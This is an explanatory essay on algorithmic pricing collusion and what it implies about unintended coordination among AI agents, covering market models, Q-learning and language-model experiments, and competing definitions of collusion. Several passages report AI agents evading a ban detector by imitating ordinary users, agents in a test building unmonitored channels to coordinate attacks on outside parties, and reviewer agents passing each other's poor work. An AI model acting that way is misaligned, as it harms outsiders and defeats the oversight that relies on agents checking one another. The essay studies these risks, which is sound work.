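# Algorithmic collusion as evidence about unintended coordination among AI agents

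## What is tacit collusion, and why does it bear on AI agents?

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other, without an agreement or any exchange of messages. In explicit collusion, rivals communicate to agree on prices, quantities or market shares. Two petrol stations on the same road can hold a high price for months, even if their owners have never spoken, because each owner expects the other to match any cut by the afternoon. Tacit collusion raises prices for customers just as explicit collusion does, but in most countries it is not an offence. Denicolò and Calvano, in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, attribute this leniency to a belief that people rarely manage to collude tacitly and that an authority could hardly detect it if they did.

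Many sellers no longer set prices by hand. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. In the paper's simulations, pairs of learning programs, each designed only to maximize its own firm's profit, settled on prices well above the competitive level. Later experiments with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, found similar prices. Economists still disagree about whether the programs in these simulations coordinate or merely fail to compete. The answer also matters outside economics, because AI agents that work for different people will often operate in the same setting.

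### Why rivals gain from high prices and still undercut

When all the sellers of a product raise their prices together, buyers have no cheaper rival to turn to. Some stop buying, but the rest pay the higher price, so up to a point every seller earns more profit. But each firm can then gain by charging slightly less than the others and taking their customers. If firms competed only once, prices would therefore fall until no firm could gain by cutting further.

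Economists study the problem in a Bertrand market, a model in which firms choose prices and buyers then decide what to buy. The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which no firm can raise its profit in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit, and is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. Any price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

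Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market small enough to work through with a calculator. Four firms each sell one product at a cost of 1 per unit, and all four post their prices at the same moment. Demand follows a logit formula, a standard choice in empirical work because it fits many industries:

share of buyers who choose firm i = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1]

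Here pᵢ is firm i's price, the sum runs over all four firms, 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 determines how readily buyers switch. If it were smaller, a firm would gain more customers from a slightly lower price. A firm's profit per period is its price minus 1, times its share of buyers.

| Prices in the period | One firm's profit | Each other firm's profit |
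|---|---|---|
| All four charge 1.33 (Nash price) | 0.0815 | 0.0815 |
| All four charge 2.05 (monopoly price) | 0.2011 | 0.2011 |
| One charges 1.50, the others 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| One charges 1.60, the others 2.05 | 0.355 | 0.10 |
| One charges 2.05, the others 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Lee reports the first three rows, and the other two follow from the demand formula. At the monopoly price, each firm earns almost two and a half times its Nash profit. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold earns even more, and leaves each of them with slightly less than the Nash profit. The most profitable cut is smaller, to about 1.60, because the wider margin more than makes up for the customers the firm would have gained at 1.50. The last row shows why no firm can profitably abandon the competitive price alone. If it raises its price to 2.05 while three rivals stay at 1.33, it loses more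 than nine tenths of its customers and about three quarters of its profit.

Buyers lose more than the firms gain. In Lee's market, consumer surplus (the value that buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay) falls by 0.66, from 1.02 at the Nash price to 0.36 at the monopoly price, while the four firms together gain only about 0.48. Nobody receives the difference, which arises because nearly a quarter of buyers purchase nothing at the monopoly price, compared with fewer than two in a hundred at the Nash price.

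To compare one market with another, researchers rescale profit into a collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain:

collusion index = (average profit per firm − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would at the Nash price and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. In the four-firm market, an average profit of 0.141 gives an index of 0.5.

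A low index does not always mean competition. If all four firms charged 3.00, most buyers would leave, each firm would earn about 0.034, and the index would be roughly −0.4, even though buyers would be worse off than under a cartel. A price war below the Nash price also produces a negative index, so Lee reports prices alongside profits. Some papers, including *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), compute their index from prices instead, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. A high index also does not show how the firms reached it. When one firm cuts its price to 1.50 and takes most of its rivals' customers, the index for that period is still a little above 0.5.

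### Patience and punishment

Firms in real markets compete repeatedly, so a firm that cuts its price today has to consider what its rivals will charge tomorrow. A firm with a reward-punishment strategy keeps its price high as long as its rivals do, and responds to a price cut by lowering its own price, either temporarily or permanently.

Suppose that all four firms charge the monopoly price and that each would respond to any cut by charging the Nash price for ever. Whether a cut pays then depends on how much a firm cares about later profit. Economists express this as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1: profit one period ahead counts δ times as much as profit now, profit two periods ahead δ² times as much, and so on. Holding the monopoly price is worth 0.2011/(1 − δ). The best cut brings 0.355 once and 0.0815 in every period afterwards, which is worth 0.355 + 0.0815δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at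 least as good as cutting when

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

This threshold is easy to meet. A firm that resets its price daily and faces an interest rate of 5 percent a year has a discount factor above 0.999. With two firms instead of four, the threshold drops to about 0.40, as Calvano and colleagues note, because an undercutter then has only one rival's customers to take. The punishment also need not be permanent. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value in their main simulations, two periods of Nash pricing would cost an undercutter in the four-firm market about 0.22 in profit, more than the gain of about 0.15 from the cut.

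The calculation illustrates a general result called the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it for infinitely repeated games. If the players care enough about the future, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others can hold it to can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. The economist James Friedman's version fits the four-firm market. It shows that patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to one-shot Nash play by threatening to return to Nash play forever if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because once the others charge the Nash price, a firm can do no better than charge it too.

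At a discount factor of 0.95, the monopoly price is an equilibrium of the repeated four-firm market, but so is every common price between it and the Nash price, and so is Nash pricing in every period. The theorem shows which outcomes players could sustain once they reached them. It does not explain how firms that cannot talk would settle on one of these many equilibria, and it does not model learning. A program that learns by trial and error might never find a collusive equilibrium, or it might settle at high prices that are not an equilibrium.

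The theory is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Fudenberg and Maskin recall that in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each side gains by betraying the other, cooperation breaks down in theory if both sides know which round is the last (they add that people often cooperate in long finite games anyway). For this reason, Lee tells the pricing agents only that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used instructions to set how patient language-model agents should be. Pairs with a long horizon priced about 22 percent above the Nash price, while pairs with a short one stayed close to it. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it does not show that the agents reason as the theory assumes.

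### Q-learners and language-model agents

Two sorts of program supply most of the experimental evidence. The older is Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. In Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period and an action is one of 15 permitted prices. Each program therefore keeps a table of 225 rows and 15 columns, 3,375 numbers in all. In each period it goes to the row for the current situation and usually picks the price with the highest number. Sometimes it picks a price at random, constantly at the start and hardly ever by the end, because it can learn only about prices it has tried. Then it observes its profit and revises the one number it has just used:

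new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight the program gives to its latest experience. The program starts with no knowledge of demand and treats its rival's last price as one more feature of the situation. This kind of learning is slow. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle into stable behaviour. A single Q-learner in a stable environment is guaranteed to find the best policy under known conditions. That guarantee does not extend to two Q-learners together, because each keeps changing the environment in which the other learns.

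A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a situation in text and choose actions repeatedly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such agents into the same kind of market and told them in ordinary words to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not hint that an agent should collude, retaliate or avoid price wars, and the agents did not know that their competitor was a computer. Lee's prompt is shorter. The model reads that it is the pricing manager of one firm, along with the number of firms, the cost of a unit and the prices it may charge. Each round it receives a table of the last 20 rounds, together with a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each that it wrote the round before, and it replies with a price and two new notes. The table and notes are its only memory of earlier rounds.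 Unlike a Q-learner, it starts with knowledge from its training. The text used to train language models includes textbook treatments of competition among a few sellers, as Keppo and colleagues point out, so an agent may bring ideas about price wars to its first round. It also needs no training period in the market, and the agents in Fish and colleagues' study reached high prices within a few dozen rounds.

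### From prices to agents in general

This literature is relevant to people who study AI agents, even if they have no interest in prices. Each program has an ordinary goal, one a shop owner might give a new manager. Nobody asks the programs to coordinate or gives them a channel for doing so. The firms they act for, their principals, may profit from the outcome, while buyers bear the cost. The buyers are outsiders, meaning that the agents' joint conduct affects them but they have no agent in the game and no share in the gains. Someone who examined any one program in isolation would find it doing what its owner wanted.

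Pricing also offers a benchmark. An economist can compute the Nash price and the monopoly price before an experiment begins, then compare the agents' prices with both. It is much harder to say how agents that write software together or handle a company's correspondence would have behaved without coordination.

Drawing a lesson about AI agents from high prices in a simulated market takes three inferences. One is that the agents coordinate. Denicolò and Calvano report the sceptics' reply that the programs may simply have failed to learn the competitive equilibrium, in which case better software would fix the problem. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both returned to high prices, as a reward-punishment strategy requires. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs and found the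 same pattern. They then computed the most profitable way to exploit each program's partner, which raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. The apparent punishment therefore did not deter the deviation that a competent rival would choose. Whether such programs collude also depends partly on the definition of collusion, which economists dispute.

Concluding that nobody intended the result requires a further inference. No experimenter in these studies wrote an instruction to collude, but people did choose the agents' goal, time horizon and information. Fish and colleagues found that changing a few innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions moved prices substantially, so the outcome has human causes even if nobody intended it.

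The remaining inference is that the same thing would happen elsewhere, in real markets or in work that has nothing to do with prices. The conditions in the simulated markets favor collusion. The same few sellers meet in every period, each sees all the prices at once, no newcomer arrives to undercut them, and each seller's only decision is whether to move one number up or down. In most of the experiments the sellers also run the same program. Lee finds, as do Keppo and colleagues, that prices can change a good deal when the programs differ.

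## When does cooperation among AI agents count as collusion?

Most cooperation among AI agents is welcome. When two self-driving cars let each other merge, both arrive sooner and nobody loses. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. They argue that this problem is fairly well defined for any given set of agents. But somebody has to choose the set, and if it contains only the sellers in a market, then sellers who raise their prices together also improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use skill at cooperating to exclude others.

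Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat collusion as one of three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, the agents want the same outcome but do not reach it. The report gives the example of a model trained on American driving conventions paired with one trained on Indian conventions. The two conventions call for yielding to an emergency vehicle on opposite sides, and the pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. In conflict, agents whose goals only partly overlap end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the rest. Fishing crews that empty a shared lake are in conflict in this sense. In collusion, agents cooperate when they ought to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of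 a problem as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' objectives and not from a lack of skill.

Their short definition of AI collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems, but it doesn't specify who has to object to the cooperation. For example, the owners of two shops may be pleased that their pricing agents have stopped undercutting each other.

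### Five cases

More specific definitions disagree, and the disagreements are easiest to see when every definition faces the same cases.

- Two sellers: the pricing agents of two rival shops keep their prices high, and each answers a price cut by the other with a cut of its own.
- Two copies: two rival shops use the same model. Each copy reads its own shop's costs and sales and posts the same high price, without ever looking at the other shop.
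- A buyers' pool: the purchasing agents of ten small clinics openly place one joint order and get a lower price than any clinic could get alone.
- Two reviewers: two agents in one company check each other's code, and each approves poor work by the other.
- Safety reports: the agents of two rival airlines exchange confidential reports of engine faults.

The sellers and the reviewers look like colluders, and the airlines do not. The copies and the clinics are harder to place.

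In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that firms collude when they use a reward-punishment strategy to hold prices above the competitive level. This definition suits pricing well. It covers the two sellers and none of the others. It excludes the copies because neither would respond if the other cut its price. It also excludes any high price that doesn't depend on a threat, which matters for the evidence on learning algorithms. Experimenters can test for this kind of collusion, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced one program to undercut. However, the definition is about prices. Two reviewers could also reward and punish each other, by rejecting the work of anyone who rejects theirs, but applying the definition to them would require a substitute for the competitive price.

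### Secrecy and broken rules

Definitions of collusion from AI safety research often start with secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it as secret coordination among agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended and benefits them at others' expense. The coordination may be tacit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has nearly the same definition.

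The two sellers don't fit this definition well, because they display their prices publicly and conceal nothing. One could read "secret" more loosely, to mean that no outsider has noticed, but then the same conduct would stop being collusion as soon as a regulator looked at it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also warns that AI systems may collude without any explicit malicious intent. That warning seems to need the looser reading, since an agent with no intentions can hardly be hiding them. The airlines' reports, by contrast, are confidential but harmless. The legal paper *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) avoids the difficulty by defining collusion as "covert or coordinated" cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society, which makes secrecy optional.

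An experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that secrecy is often a response to enforcement. They gave 100 of the 1,000 agents on a simulated social network the shared aim of spreading false news. In one version, a detector periodically banned agents it identified as malicious. After seeing others banned, the remaining malicious agents kept the same aim but began to imitate ordinary users, and the detector caught fewer of them. Agents that nobody polices, as in most tacit pricing, have no reason to hide, so a definition of collusion that requires secrecy would miss it where there is the least oversight.

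Defining collusion as a breach of the designer's rules works better for agents inside one organisation. The LessWrong post *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. The two reviewers meet this definition, and nobody has to show that either gained. The two sellers don't meet it, because a pricing agent whose role is to maximise its shop's profit is performing that role when it helps to keep prices high. No single designer is responsible for the whole market, so the sellers also have no designer's rules to break.

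Competition law could take the place of the missing designer, but Hammond and colleagues point out that existing legislation may not cover collusion between AI systems, and in most countries tacit collusion is not an offence even between people. A definition based on the law would have the same gaps, and would count identical conduct by identical agents as collusion in one country and as ordinary business in another.

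### Agreement, communication and reaction

If collusion required an agreement, the two sellers would again not count as colluding, but the clinics and the airlines would. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a weaker requirement in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They build detectors that read the internal states of language models, so they need to label each episode as collusive or not. They define a group as colluding if its members have communicated and this leads them to take harmful actions. Without communication, they call the behavior only coordination. But they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so under their definition a posted price can serve as a message.

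Communication in this sense occurs in almost any market where rivals see each other's prices. The definition is narrower because it also requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without receiving the communication. Rose and colleagues regard this condition as the ideal, but in practice they require only a correlation between communication and harmful action, because a monitor usually cannot rerun events with a message removed. If each of the two copies is shown the other's prices and ignores them, the correlational version of the definition can still include the pair, although the causal version excludes it. Pricing experiments can test for causation, since the experimenter can change one agent's price and see whether the other responds.

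It therefore seems more useful to ask whether the agents react to each other than whether they agreed or talked. The sellers do react to each other, while the copies' prices move together because of a common cause, their shared training. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can supply the information that must reach two decisions for them to become correlated.

Reaction is not a perfect test either. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a close copy of itself should reason that the copy will probably choose as it does. Such an agent would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because it would expect its copy to cooperate too. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning as a way for similar AI agents to avoid conflict, but two sellers could also use it to keep prices high without messages, threats or a later round in which to punish each other. Each would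 be acting on a belief about the other's conduct without reacting to anything the other had done. A strict reaction test therefore can't distinguish copies that count on each other from copies that ignore each other.

### Gain and harm

In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) formally define collusion without requiring secrecy or agreement. According to Rose and colleagues, the paper starts with three elements of the usual concept: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. It keeps only the third, on the ground that victims suffer the same harm whether or not anyone conspired or intended it.

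The definition compares two joint policies, π and π′. A joint policy is a full description of how every agent in the game will act in each situation. Let C be a group of at least two agents and V a separate group with at least one member. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every j in C, and Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every i in V

where U is an agent's expected payoff. The policy is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are equilibria of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use the same inequalities to describe two players in a card game who secretly share their hands.

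For example, in Lee's four-firm market, let π be Nash pricing in every period and π′ be the monopoly price, backed by a threat to return permanently to Nash pricing after any price cut. Under π′, every firm earns more and buyers lose. But the victims have to be players in the game, and Lee's market represents buyers only as a demand formula, so they must be added as a player whose payoff is the consumer surplus. π′ is then weakly collusive. It is also strongly collusive if the firms are patient enough for the threat to make the monopoly price an equilibrium. If the four firms instead charged the monopoly price regardless of what their rivals did, each could gain by cutting its price, and the policy would be only weakly collusive. The strong form therefore captures much of Harrington's definition without mentioning punishment.

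Rose and colleagues object that the definition brings intention back in, because it assigns each agent a payoff and language models may have no coherent preferences. This goes too far, because the payoff can belong to the principal. A shop's profit, for example, is in its accounts whether or not its pricing agent wants anything. Their example of a 2026 incident is harder to answer. Agents that OpenAI was testing built unmonitored channels among themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on outside parties, including the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face was harmed, but no agent ended up worse off, and none was clearly better off except by the goals the test had set. Rose and colleagues therefore let outside parties, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful, regardless of whether the agents value them.

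The two reviewers raise the same difficulty. They work for one company, which loses when bad code gets through, and nobody pays an agent for an approval. They gain only if a score, such as the number of tasks each has completed, counts as a gain. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases by including collusion between agents with complementary interests. Unlike sellers, who are always tempted to undercut each other, the reviewers each do best if both approve everything. Their only reason not to is the purpose of the review, which neither is pursuing. Such cases matter for safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check or challenge another.

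The table applies four of the definitions to the five cases. It compares the shops' prices with the Nash price, and the outcomes for the clinics and airlines with what would happen if each acted separately.

| Case | Harrington | Ren and colleagues | Foxabbott and colleagues, weak form | Rose and colleagues, correlational form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | Yes | No | Yes, against buyers | Yes, if the operator regards high prices as harmful |
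| Two copies | No | No | Yes, against buyers | Only if they can see each other's prices and the operator objects |
| Buyers' pool | No | No | Yes, against the supplier | Only if the operator objects |
| Two reviewers | No | Only if they hide it and gain by it | Only if an approval counts as a gain | Yes, if each has seen the other's approvals |
| Safety reports | No | No | Only if someone else loses by it | Only if the operator objects |

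### Harm compared with what?

Under the formal definition, a policy is collusive only relative to another policy, and the choice of that baseline can decide whether it counts as collusive. Suppose the four firms had been charging 3.00 and then all moved to the monopoly price of 2.05. Each firm's profit would rise from about 0.034 to 0.2011, and consumer surplus from about 0.02 to 0.36. Because nobody loses, the monopoly price is not collusive relative to that baseline.

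Now suppose all four firms start at the monopoly price of 2.05, and two of them cut to 1.60. By Lee's demand formula, each firm that cuts its price earns about 0.24 instead of 0.20, and each of the others drops to about 0.07. Two agents gain and two lose, which satisfies the weak definition. Yet this is price competition, and buyers are better off, with a surplus of about 0.63. To avoid calling it collusion, one has to hold that buyers have a claim to competitive prices and that sellers have no claim to protection from cheaper rivals. Most economists would agree, but that judgement doesn't follow from the inequalities.

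In a pricing model, the Nash price provides a numerical benchmark for judging whether agents are colluding. Such a benchmark is harder to define in some other markets. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) studies tacit collusion between two traders in a market where prices fluctuate at random and also depend on the traders' own actions, so a single fixed price would be a poor benchmark.

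In a market, the baseline for measuring collusion is the absence of cooperation, but joint work has no such competitive level. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses full cooperation as the baseline. It examines teams of language-model agents in which some members may form a coalition and pursue a goal of their own. It measures collusion as regret relative to the cooperative optimum, which is how far the team falls short of the best result it could have achieved together.

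This works when someone has given the team an objective, and the result depends on whose interests the objective includes. If the objective is the four firms' total profit, the monopoly price has zero regret and competition looks like the failure. If the objective also includes consumer surplus, pricing at cost is best, and regret is about 0.18 at the monopoly price but only about 0.0025 at the Nash price.

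An experimenter can also get a baseline by removing whatever made the cooperation possible. Zeng and Rudzicz compare games in which two players have a secret channel with games in which nobody has one. The equivalent for the two reviewers would be to have each review the same code without knowing who wrote it. If approvals fell, the relationship between the agents would explain the difference. But a reviewer that passes everyone's bad code would show no difference, and neither would a copy that charges a high price whatever its rival is. The comparison therefore measures how much the agents' dealings with each other contributed, but not whether outsiders got what they were owed.

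When the clinics place a joint order, they gain and their supplier loses, just as buyers lose to the two sellers. If the supplier is a monopolist, the joint order may bring the price closer to the competitive level. If the supplier is one of many small firms that barely cover their costs, the same order may push the price below that level and drive some of them out of the market. The clinics do the same thing in both cases, so anyone who calls it collusion in one and fair bargaining in the other is relying on a view about what the supplier is entitled to charge.

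Even sharing the safety reports can count as collusion under the harm test, because an outsider, such as a third airline that never sees the reports, may lose passengers as its two rivals become safer. To avoid calling this collusion, one has to say that no airline is entitled to have its competitors stay dangerous. One might still argue that the third airline is entitled to see the reports, since its passengers' lives are at stake. Its complaint would then be about exclusion, the risk that Dafoe and colleagues raise, and the remedy would be to share the reports more widely.

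Rose and colleagues leave the decision to the operator, so at least someone makes it openly. But the operator may have its own interests. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can profit from high prices, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging whether its sellers' agents are harming buyers.

### The case for keeping intention

People ordinarily use the word collusion for something deliberate, and there are practical reasons to keep it that way. Without intention, the harm-based definition covers two copies that have never taken any notice of each other, and it is strange to call that collusion. Some remedies also require a participant who knows about the scheme and can report it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes two of these, leniency and whistleblowing, among the methods that people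 have developed against collusion. They wouldn't work on a Q-learner, which doesn't know of any scheme to report. Intention also helps to predict what happens after an intervention. Agents with a shared aim may look for another route when one is blocked, as the malicious agents on the simulated social network did. Programs that arrived at high prices through a quirk of their learning rule have no shared aim that would lead them to look for one.

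One argument against requiring intention is that customers pay the same price whether or not the sellers intended to collude. If collusion required intention, shops could hand their pricing to simple learning programs and collect monopoly profits without anyone having colluded. Intention is also hard to identify in software. Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to ascribe any intent to basic systems such as trading algorithms, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* suggests that ascribing intent in the traditional sense may be impossible for AI agents in general. Someone could inspect every number in a Q-learner's table and still not know what would count as an intention.

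Language-model agents write down plans and reasons, which may make their intentions easier to identify. But Rose and colleagues report that in one environment where agents colluded without instructions to do so, they described the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The agents may still have intended to collude in the other episodes, but a definition that required stated intent would have missed nearly every case.

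Much of what intention is meant to capture can be established without attributing intentions to the agents. An experimenter can change one agent's behavior to test whether the other's depends on it, which distinguishes the two sellers from copies that ignore each other. Blame can rest with the principals, whose knowledge can be investigated with the usual kinds of evidence. A shop owner who discovers that the pricing agent punishes every discount by a rival, and leaves it running because profits are up, has an ordinary human intention.

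## Do simple learning algorithms coordinate, or do they only fail to compete?

A high price alone doesn't show whether two programs coordinate. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak let Q-learners compete in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price follows from total supply. The programs restricted output, which raised the price, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But they also tried programs that had no memory of earlier periods and gave no weight to later profit. These programs restricted output even more, although they couldn't detect a rival's defection or take future punishment into account. Calvano and colleagues suggest that Waltman and Kaymak's programs may have failed to learn the best strategy. They designed their 2020 experiment to examine strategies as well as prices.

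### The forced price cut

In the main version, two Q-learners sell slightly different products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. The Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and the 15 permitted prices run from 1.43 to 1.97. At the settings the paper examines most closely, a program still picks its price at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2 percent of the time after a million. A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. Sessions took from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the programs explored.

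Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination of learning rate and exploration they tried. At the main settings, the average was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

For the forced price cut, they chose the price that would earn the undercutting program the most in a single period, and the other program kept following its learned strategy. Typically, in pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other program responded by lowering its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. In most cases both programs were back at their old prices within five to seven periods. The program that had cut its price lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

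This test is more direct evidence about coordination than the price level is. If two programs charge 1.78 because they have never learned that a lower price sells more, a forced cut should be profitable. If each keeps its price high because it has learned that the other will respond to a cut, the response should be visible and should cost the undercutter more than it gains. Calvano and colleagues found the second pattern. They also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Programs without memory, which cannot react to an earlier cut, had a profit index only slightly above the 0.12 that the coarse price grid alone can produce. When the team lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that later losses mattered much less, the index fell to 0.16.

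In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Timo Klein also found high prices when two Q-learners took turns setting them, so the result doesn't depend on firms moving simultaneously. Each learner sets its price knowing what its rival currently charges and that the rival can't change it until its next turn. But Calvano and colleagues note that being committed to a price may itself help firms coordinate, and that real pricing software can adjust faster than this model allows.

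### Punishment, or a return to habit?

The forced cut shows that the rival responds and that the response makes one particular deviation unprofitable. A reward-punishment strategy has to make undercutting unprofitable in general. In their replication, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a cleverer deviation is profitable. They also forced programs to raise their prices. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, much as it would have responded to an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same thing in this market. These cuts could still be punishment, because a strategy in a repeated game may punish any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, but punishing a rise would be a strange way to run a cartel.

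A simpler explanation is that these pairs return to their usual prices whatever happens. Once learning stops, a pair of programs follows a fixed rule that turns the last two prices into the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so every sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final price or cycle, so these pairs were bound to return to high prices after a forced cut. For comparison, the researchers tested pairs whose tables were filled with random numbers. Even these returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, although they took almost three times as long.

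Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that after a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which they thought a system merely returning to a stable price would not do. But a Q-learner's table can hold very different replies to two nearly identical pairs of prices, so the route back to 1.78 can pass through much lower prices.

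Early training may explain why price rises and price cuts provoke the same reply. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program can't learn to collude while its rival prices at random, because the best reply to random prices involves no reward or punishment. In this market, that best reply is a price between 1.5 and 1.6, close to the supposed punishment price. Some of the response to a price change may therefore be what each program learned while its rival was still choosing at random, though this is a conjecture.

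Two further tests suggest that the programs had not learned a general rule of retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each trained program with a scripted rival that cooperated until the program undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it. The researchers also swapped partners between independently trained pairs without letting the programs learn further, and the price-based collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs could have stored a punishment strategy, since a hand-written one fits in the same table.

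Changing partners matters less if the programs keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues exchanged partners with learning switched on, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose quickly, with learning complete in less than a tenth of the original time. Each pair seems to learn a convention that works only between those two programs, but new partners can build another. In a version with 20 prices, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices survived a change of partner when each program could see only its own last price. This is also a problem for the punishment account, because a program that never sees its rival's price has no direct way to tell who has cheated.

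The two teams still disagree about how close the programs come to an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed, and that in the rest, a program could have gained very little profit by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only one-step improvements, while their own allows a rival to plan a whole series of price changes. They retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still raised profit by 10.4 percent, compared with 17.5 percent in their main population. The sample is small, but the results suggest that longer training removes only some of the mistakes.

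### How learning can go wrong

If punishment doesn't keep prices high, the simplest alternative explanation is imperfect exploration. A Q-learner discovers that a lower price would be more profitable only if it tries that price often enough, and for long enough for its rival's behavior to settle. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin studied programs that buy and sell a storable good, with battery operators as the application. The programs soon behaved as if they were colluding, and Abada and Lambin argued that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy.

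One result from Calvano and colleagues fits the idea that high prices come from too little exploration. When they set all the initial profit estimates very high and switched off random exploration, so that a program abandoned a price only when it earned less than estimated, the programs colluded almost perfectly. Other results fit badly. Over most of the range they tried, more exploration came with higher profits, and in the three-firm market it raised the profit index from 0.64 to about 0.75. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that prices fell when they offered the programs 200 prices instead of 15, which spreads the same exploration more thinly. Exploration seems to work in both directions, because the programs need a good deal of it to find a stable high price together, but once it fades they no longer try the deviations that would be profitable.

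Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel made a related criticism in *Artificial Collusion* (2026). They showed that the pattern of price cut, response and recovery can come from strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a reward-punishment scheme. Excluding such cases requires checking every possible deviation, which they did for a market with two prices. With 15 prices and 225 situations, each program has 15²²⁵ possible strategies, too many to list, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could compute the best reply to each trained program.

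A different mechanism makes two programs raise their prices together even if neither remembers anything about the other. Banchio and Mantegazza describe it in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2023). Suppose that Calvano and colleagues' two firms may charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price. By the demand formula, their profits per period are:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
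|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.118 | 0.338 |

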